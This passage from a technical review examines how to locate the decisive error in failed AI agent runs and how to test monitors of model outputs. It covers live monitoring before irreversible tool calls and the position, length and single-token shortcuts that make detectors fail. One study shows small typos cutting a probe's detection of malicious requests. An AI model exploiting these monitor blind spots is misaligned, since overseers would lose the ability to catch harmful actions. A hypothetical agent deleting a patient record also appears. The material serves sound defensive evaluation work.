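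On its own, this score tends to point too late. An agent that clicks on the wrong link at step 12 may spend many later steps on error messages and failed attempts to recover, and these look worse than the click. SOAP therefore passes part of each step's score back to the steps it drew on:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Bᵢ is the average score of the steps after i, weighted by each one's attention to step i. Suppose the pharmacy agent's steps 4, 9 and 12 score 2, 3 and 1, step 9 attends only to step 4, and step 12 attends only to step 9. With γ = 0.6, step 4 (the wrong web page) rises to 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 and now ranks above step 9 (the wrong dose), which rises to 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6.

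With hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B, this adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the algorithm-built runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the hand-built ones. Simply favouring earlier steps gave at most 40.7% on the algorithm-built runs, so the attention weights do more than correct for position. The hand-built result is less certain because the test used only half of those runs, 29 in all, so each run is worth 3.4 points. SOAP still needs some step labels. The researchers used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose the band, the layers and γ.

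Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, present OAT, a method that learns only from successful runs, in this case about 100 from another benchmark. It models how hidden states normally develop over a run and flags the steps that deviate most, though an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong. On Who&When, its three highest-scoring steps included the decisive one in 45% of runs. A single random step was the decisive one in 13.7%, so three random steps would include it in about 41%, and OAT's gain is small. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, OAT's single highest-scoring step was the decisive one in only 5% to 17% of runs.

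### Drops in step reward

Some models already contain a rough score for each step as a by-product of their training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning with an earlier version of the same model:

A = β log(π / π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to a token, π_ref is the probability from the earlier version, and β is a constant. If training has reduced an action's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the logarithm is about −1.39, which suggests that the action does not help to complete the task. The paper proves that if training has reached its optimum, A is exactly the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the model's average choice at that point. For real models, A approximates the advantage.

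The method combines the token scores within each step and selects the step with the lowest result as the decisive error. It needs no labels and performed nearly as well as AgenTracer on the hand-built part of Who&When. It requires both versions of the model, which few companies publish, but pairs of open models can score other models' runs, as they did here.

### Which method finds the most

The table gives the exact-step accuracy of several methods on Who&When. The last column weights the two groups by their number of runs.

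| Method | Model | Algorithm-built teams | Hand-built team | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14% |
| Whole log, one prompt | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Whole log, one prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 27.6% | 41% |
| AgenTracer | trained Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% | 32% |
| TrajDebug | Qwen3-235B | 48.4% | 22.4% | 40% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% | 42% |
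| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | not given | not given | 53% |

Qi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a single prompt, and it roughly matched TrajDebug and ReCast. Stronger models have appeared since, so a specialised method now needs to beat a stronger baseline than most of these studies used. DeFA has the clearest lead, and SOAP and ReCast do well on long runs for the size of their models. The figures come from different studies with different prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

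An exact match may also matter less than these comparisons suggest, because advice that points to roughly the right place seems to be enough to help an agent on a second attempt. Qi and colleagues diagnosed failed runs, gave the agent the diagnosis as advice, and had it retry the task. Across three sets of tasks, the average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with advice from TrajDebug, and to 87.3% with advice from a single prompt to the same model.

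### How firm the labels are

All these accuracies assume that each run has one correct label, but some runs have none under the formal definition. Suppose the pharmacy agent orders the wrong dose and also enters the wrong delivery address. If correcting either mistake would not stop the agent from making the other, the order would still fail, so no single correction saves the run.

Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem in the 88 failed runs they labelled. They mark every step that is wrong, stays uncorrected and contributes to the failure, whether or not fixing it alone would have been enough. They say annotators cannot really apply the usual test, because they have no perfect replacement action and cannot re-run the agents from the corrected step. On these labels, OAT reached an F1 of 0.435, compared with 0.411 for a standard anomaly detector applied to each step separately and 0.181 for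 GPT-5.

Replaying a run can identify the wrong step as decisive because agents behave differently from one run to the next. AgenTracer's published procedure replays each correction once, starting with the earliest step. If the decisive error is at step 10 and the agent would avoid it by luck in one replay out of ten, there is a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one of the replays for steps 1 to 9 succeeds by luck. The procedure would then label a harmless step as decisive. The remedy, as with resampling reasoning traces, is to replay each step many times with and without the correction and compare the success rates, which takes much more compute.

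Annotators agree more about the decisive step in customer-service runs than in programming runs. Qi and colleagues had three people label each of 486 failed runs. Their chance-corrected agreement on the decisive step was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for programming tasks, which averaged 120 steps. TrajDebug found 52.8% of the decisive steps in the customer-service runs and 24.4% in the programming runs. Another careful reader might have chosen the same step as TrajDebug in some of the programming runs counted as misses.

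Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, consists of runs in which researchers inserted errors. The labels for these errors are more certain, but the errors may be easier to find. On 300 of the benchmark's text runs, Deng and colleagues found that judges reading the whole log were right 68% to 72% of the time, compared with 15% to 18% on the original benchmark. Jin and colleagues reached 91% after training on other runs from Who&When Pro. The runs are also shorter, so a random guess was right 26% of the time. An operator should not expect similar accuracy on failures that arise naturally.

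The position of the decisive step also varies between datasets. In the hand-built runs of Who&When, it comes at about step 15 of 52 on average. In the runs that Qi and colleagues collected, it often comes in the middle or later, because those agents gather information before making the choices that matter. A tracer that has learned to favour early steps would do badly on those runs.

### Diagnosis and live monitoring

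These studies test diagnosis after a known failure. The benchmarks contain only failed runs, and although Jin and colleagues also train on successful runs, they test only on failed ones. A method that picks the highest-scoring step will pick one even in a run without mistakes, so its accuracy doesn't show how often it would interrupt an agent that was doing well.

It also does not show whether the method would detect harm in a run that succeeds. If the pharmacy agent orders the right drug but deletes another patient's record along the way, the task counts as a success. The run then has no decisive error by definition, so a benchmark of this kind would never include the deletion.

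Most of the methods also depend on later steps. DeFA uses summaries of what came afterwards, SOAP passes scores backwards, and TrajDebug checks whether the agent repaired each error. OAT takes only milliseconds once it has the hidden states, and Yeh and colleagues describe it as fast enough for real-time use. But it divides each step's number by the length of the finished run, which isn't available during live monitoring.

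OAT's alarm threshold would also be a problem, because it is set so that about a fifth of the steps in successful runs exceed it. If false alarms were independent, a successful run of ten steps would have an 89% chance of at least one. That setting may suit an engineer who already knows that the run failed, but it would make a live monitor unusable.

A judge that reads step by step and the first stage of TrajDebug, which looks for contradictions with earlier text, can both work live because they need only the run so far. Neither can tell whether the agent is about to correct itself. In the 50 runs that Qi and colleagues annotated, even a perfect error detector would have raised between seven and eight alarms per run, only one of them at the decisive step. Jin and colleagues mention AgentForesight, which looks for decisive errors in unfinished runs. That is closer to what a live monitor has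 to do.

Tests on both successful and failed runs are more informative about false alarms. Oh and colleagues used their reward score to predict whether customer-service agents had succeeded. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the same conversations, scored 0.52 to 0.73 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.90 on retail tasks. But Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining the reward scores for each task. Both methods also scored complete conversations, so the results don't show how early a warning would have come.

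### Before a call that cannot be undone

A live monitor can let many errors pass because the agent will repair them, but not when the next tool call sends an email, deletes a file or places an order. TrajDebug treats such irreversible changes as a reason to keep an error on its list, but only after they have happened. To prevent the harm, a monitor has to check the call after the agent writes it and before the software runs it.

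At that moment the decisive error may already be several steps old. When the pharmacy agent writes "submit" at step 12, the monitor has to hold the call, look at the order form from step 9, and trace "40 mg" back to the web page from step 4, where it can see that the page describes a different drug. Because these links all lead to earlier steps, a dependency graph like DeFA's could supply them in time, although Deng and colleagues tested theirs only on finished runs. Oh and colleagues' score could also be applied to the text of a call before it runs, but a short call such as "submit" may look normal.

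The monitor could begin this search early, since a probe can often predict that a model will call a tool before the model has reasoned about it. It would still need to check the final arguments, because the probe predicts whether the agent will make a call, not what dose the call will contain. Limiting the full search to calls that cannot be undone would reduce computation and delays. This would require a reliable list of those calls, including ordinary-looking commands such as one that overwrites a file with no backup.

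## How to test whether a monitor looks in the right place

Tracing the pharmacy agent's "40 mg" back to a web page takes a different ability from recognising that the page describes the wrong drug. The first task belongs to a locator and the second to a judge, even if one model does both.

### Why one overall score is not enough

Suppose the locator selects the decisive claim in 80% of bad answers, and the judge recognises 90% of the bad claims it receives. The monitor then catches 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the bad answers. A perfect judge would raise this only to 80%, while a perfect locator would raise it to 90%. A monitor with a 90% locator and an 80% judge also catches 72%, but improving its judge would help more.

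The overall score also includes alarms raised for the wrong reason. If the judge wrongly flags at least one harmless claim in 20% of answers, independently of its other mistakes, the monitor raises an alarm on 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.20, or 77.6%, of bad answers. The extra 5.6 points are counted as detections, but those alarms would send a pharmacist to the wrong sentence.

A judge can misjudge a claim even after the locator has found it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compares a judge that receives only a claim with one that also receives the source document. The document helped on all eleven fact-checking benchmarks, but extra material can also hurt. Across the paper's categories of defect, the source raised the share of errors caught by an average of 0.21 where the evidence was entirely outside the answer, and lowered it by 0.10 where the evidence was entirely in the answer.

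A locator can fail by selecting words that assert nothing. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, studied models that describe pictures. A caption such as "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people without claiming that the picture shows any. When each detector was set to flag 10% of correct claims about objects, trained detectors flagged 56% of these mentions on average, and detectors without training flagged 31%. In a medical answer, "Never take 40 mg" could cause the same false alarm. Training on mentions without claims helped, but for the four newer models it took much more data and made the detectors miss more real errors.

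In a reasoning trace, the operator also has to decide what counts as finding the error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. A locator that finds this step could be good enough to raise an alarm but not to explain the mistake.

### What random checking would catch

A locator should at least beat random choice. Divide a text into n segments, of which d are decisive, and check k of them at random without repeats. There are C(n, k) possible selections, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A selection misses every decisive segment if all k come from the other n − d, so:

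probability of missing all = C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

With 100 segments and ten checks, the results are:

| Decisive segments | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 33% |

If three of 100 segments are decisive and the monitor checks 10 at random, the probability that it misses all three is (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.727. It would have to check 54 segments to have a 90% chance of hitting at least one.

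A locator's score means little without the number of segments it could select. If only one segment out of 100 is decisive, a locator that includes it among ten choices 80% of the time does eight times as well as chance. If the locator can choose 70 segments, the same 80% is only slightly better than the 70% that random choice would reach.

Random checking does even worse when an error consists of two passages that contradict each other. The chance that ten segments chosen at random from 100 include both passages is (10 × 9) / (100 × 99), or about 0.9%.

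### Position as a shortcut

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors concentrate in the last part of long generated summaries, and models that describe pictures also make more of their errors late in the description. A detector can therefore score well by treating late words as suspicious, regardless of their content.

The position-only detector in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* shows how strong this shortcut can be. It averaged an AUROC of 0.797 across six models that described 5,000 pictures, or 0.805 with each position divided by the caption's length. Five methods that read the models' internals averaged between 0.732 and 0.813.

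The researchers then tested whether those methods depended on position. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the earlier sentences, which moved the objects towards the start. Deletion also removes information, so in a second condition they replaced the earlier sentences with uninformative text, which kept the objects roughly in place. For one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the fall in score for two detectors based on attention, but only about 20% for a detector that compares the word with parts of the picture.

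The two attention-based detectors also worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey one. But when the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, errors came earlier in the caption and both detectors fell to near chance. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that cropping the picture or adding a description to the prompt also made errors occur earlier.

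Some detectors measure more than position. Hsu and colleagues compared correct and false mentions at matching positions. One of the same attention-based detectors had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.53 on all five models they studied, while a trained probe on hidden states kept an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89.

Length offers a similar shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple statistics about answer length often matched or beat more sophisticated error detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models on chest X-rays, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised it only to 0.858. Length did not help on narrow questions with short answers (AUROC 0.449). A longer answer has more places for an error, so length can signal that an answer may contain one, but not where it is.

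### Reading one fixed token

If a monitor always reads the same position, its output depends on which token is there. David, Fomin and LeVi (*Latent Undertow*, 2026) tested a probe that detects malicious requests from the last token of a user's message. They made an average of 3.3 small edits to each message, mostly near its end, such as adding a typo to the last word or replacing a question mark with a full stop.

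At a false alarm rate of 1%, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious messages. AUROC alone would hardly have revealed the problem, because it fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

Detection drops because a typo rotates the hidden state at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect is local, and less than 15% of that rotation remains about ten tokens later. A more powerful classifier reading the same token still lost 12.5 percentage points of detection, so the problem was the probe's position. The table shows the losses for several probes in percentage points, again at a false alarm rate of 1%.

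| What the probe reads | Edits near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, highest scores | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Any method that combines many tokens limits the damage from a local edit. But when half the words contain typos, a plain average includes all the damaged tokens, while attention and the maximum can favour tokens that still carry a clear signal.

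An operator can also keep the single-token probe but move it to a different token. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message, read the hidden state at the end of that text, and discarded the text before the model answered. A probe trained this way lost 0.6 points. Training the original probe on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points.

The probe results come from one model with 8 billion parameters and concern what users write. Chatbots rarely make typos, so an equivalent test for a monitor of answers would use harmless variations that chatbots do produce, such as a missing final full stop or a list in place of a paragraph. New kinds of text may matter more than typos or these variations. On datasets absent from training, the probes' AUROC dropped from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design, even with no typos added.

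### Errors placed early, in the middle or late

Judges that read text are also less accurate at some positions than others. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with false or harmful statements inserted at different depths. A second copy of each answer had a similar but correct or harmless statement in the same place, and the judge had to prefer that copy. GPT-4o was less accurate when the error was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end, and its accuracy generally fell as answers grew longer. A classifier trained to score answers was less affected by length, but it worked best on errors near the end.

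Longer texts had more insertions, at one per thousand tokens, so the results probably understate how hard it is to notice a single wrong dose in an 8,000-token answer.

Results on long financial documents are less regular. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in 973 such documents and divided each document into three parts. Qwen3-14B scored 22.7% on errors in the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end. Six of the nine models scored lowest in the middle, but GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest there. A model received credit only if it both quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error, so a low score in the middle could mean that the model didn't find the sentence or that it misunderstood it.

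The same study tested the obvious remedy of giving the judge one piece at a time. Averaged over five model settings, this raised the share of errors found from 28% to 38% but lowered the share of reported errors that were real from 37% to 15%. A judge that reads isolated pieces also can't detect contradictions between distant passages.

A monitor can find an error and still give it too little weight. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges an original document and a copy with one altered sentence, and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. They varied the position of the altered sentence in documents of up to 19 sentences. For five of the judges, including three GPT-5.6 models, position changed the average score by about one point at most. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave lower scores when the change came early, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points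 respectively.

The more worrying result for a monitor may be that the change had so little effect on the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no position bias, yet it gave near-perfect similarity scores to 19-sentence documents after the researchers had negated the middle sentence. An operator who asks for one score on a whole answer may get a high one despite a negated claim, even though the judge has read every sentence.

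Studies of related tasks found other patterns. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025), models found faults best in the first quarter of a program and worst in the last. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested whether models could retrieve facts from long texts, which is easier than noticing that a fact is wrong. Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat were almost equally accurate at every depth. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint, and Claude-4.5-haiku's fell to nearly 50% in the middle when the task required an inference. The weak position seems to depend on the judge and the task. The newer judges in the study by Aksoy and colleagues were also mostly less biased, so an operator should measure position bias again after each change of model.

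### A test procedure

The tests need answers in which people have marked the decisive claim. Each bad answer should have a good version that differs only in that claim, such as "40 mg" in one and "4 mg" in the other.

The easiest test is to compare the monitor with a position-only baseline. The operator trains a simple classifier on each claim's position, in tokens from the start and as a share of the answer, and on the answer's length. The baseline can also include how many times an object appears and whether this is its first mention, which *HaloProbe* (2026), a detector for picture descriptions, treats as features separate from the model's internals. A monitor that scores 0.81 when the baseline scores 0.80 has barely passed. If the monitor clearly beats chance on claims matched for position, position cannot explain the result.

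The operator can check the testing procedure by randomly reassigning the labels "right" and "wrong" among the answers and repeating everything, including the choice of layer and token. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. It will be higher if the operator tries many layers and reports the best one on the same answers. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06 under chance alone, so the best of 80 independent layers would score around 0.64 on meaningless labels. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but the operator should still choose the layer on separate answers. A result near 0.5 rules out this inflation and most leaks between training and test data. It does not rule out the position shortcut, because a full shuffle also breaks the link between position and error. Shuffling only among claims at similar positions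 preserves that link, so a score that stays high after such a shuffle comes from position.

To test whether a monitor can detect anything at a given place, the operator inserts a blatant error there, such as a dose of 4,000 mg, and a harmless sentence at the same point in a second copy of the answer. If the monitor misses the error, the lack of a flag at that place in other answers is not evidence that they are correct. If it flags both copies, it is reacting to the insertion rather than the error. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic use a version of this test, with constructed transcripts that contain a harmful action. Passing shows that the monitor can detect some errors at that place, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as they seemed to be in Who&When Pro. For a probe on a reasoning trace, the operator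 should also use Han and colleagues' control for words that the model is about to write.

To check whether the monitor's verdict depends on where a claim appears, the operator moves the same claim through the text and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. "The usual adult dose of velmorane tablets is 40 mg once a day" can be sentence 3, 12, 23 or 38 without losing its meaning. The operator also tests an altered version, with 4 mg instead of 40 mg, at each position, so that a general increase in flagging towards the end isn't mistaken for better detection. The surrounding text should be about velmorane. Aksoy and colleagues found that unrelated surroundings raised the similarity scores in 19 of 21 comparisons, perhaps because nothing nearby contradicted the altered sentence. The test also needs enough answers. If the monitor catches 90% of early errors and 80% of middle ones, in separate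 samples of 100 each, the difference is only twice its standard error. Using the same answers at every position usually makes the comparison more precise.

The next step is to report results separately for each text length, with one decisive error per answer and the same alarm threshold throughout. This can show whether a good average hides failure on long texts, due to either dilution or the judge's own limits. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short agent sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A flat curve is reassuring only if it is well above chance. In one condition of that study, results stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% from 2 to 64 turns because the transcripts contained nothing that could distinguish the two classes.

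A test needs enough of the longest outputs to measure the monitor's accuracy on them separately. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted outputs by length into four equal groups and reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 for its detector across them. In the longest tenth of outputs, the AUROC was 0.865, but the margin of error was 0.08 because there were only 31 cases.

The content of the added text also matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that in retrieval from long texts, most of the loss that grows with length comes from competing statements. Forty sentences giving the doses of other migraine drugs would therefore test the velmorane monitor harder than forty more sentences about storage. The operator should run both tests to separate the effect of length from that of competition.

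Scoring locating and judging separately shows which part to repair. The locating score is the share of bad answers in which the locator's selection includes the marked claim. The locator may select only a fixed number of sentences. *FLAWS* (2025), which plants errors in scientific papers, counts a success if any excerpt a model returns matches a planted error. Such a rule needs a limit because a model that returned the whole paper would always succeed. To get the judging score, the operator skips the locator and gives the judge the marked claims and their good twins, along with the evidence the judge would have in normal use.

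The operator can multiply the two scores to predict the whole monitor's detection rate, then compare that prediction with the actual rate. Scores of 80% and 90% give a prediction of 72%. If the monitor catches only 60% of bad answers, the claims it locates may be the harder ones to judge, or a rewriting step between the two parts may have dropped a word such as "tablets". If it catches 78%, some of its alarms are probably about the wrong sentence, which the operator can check by reading the claims that triggered them.
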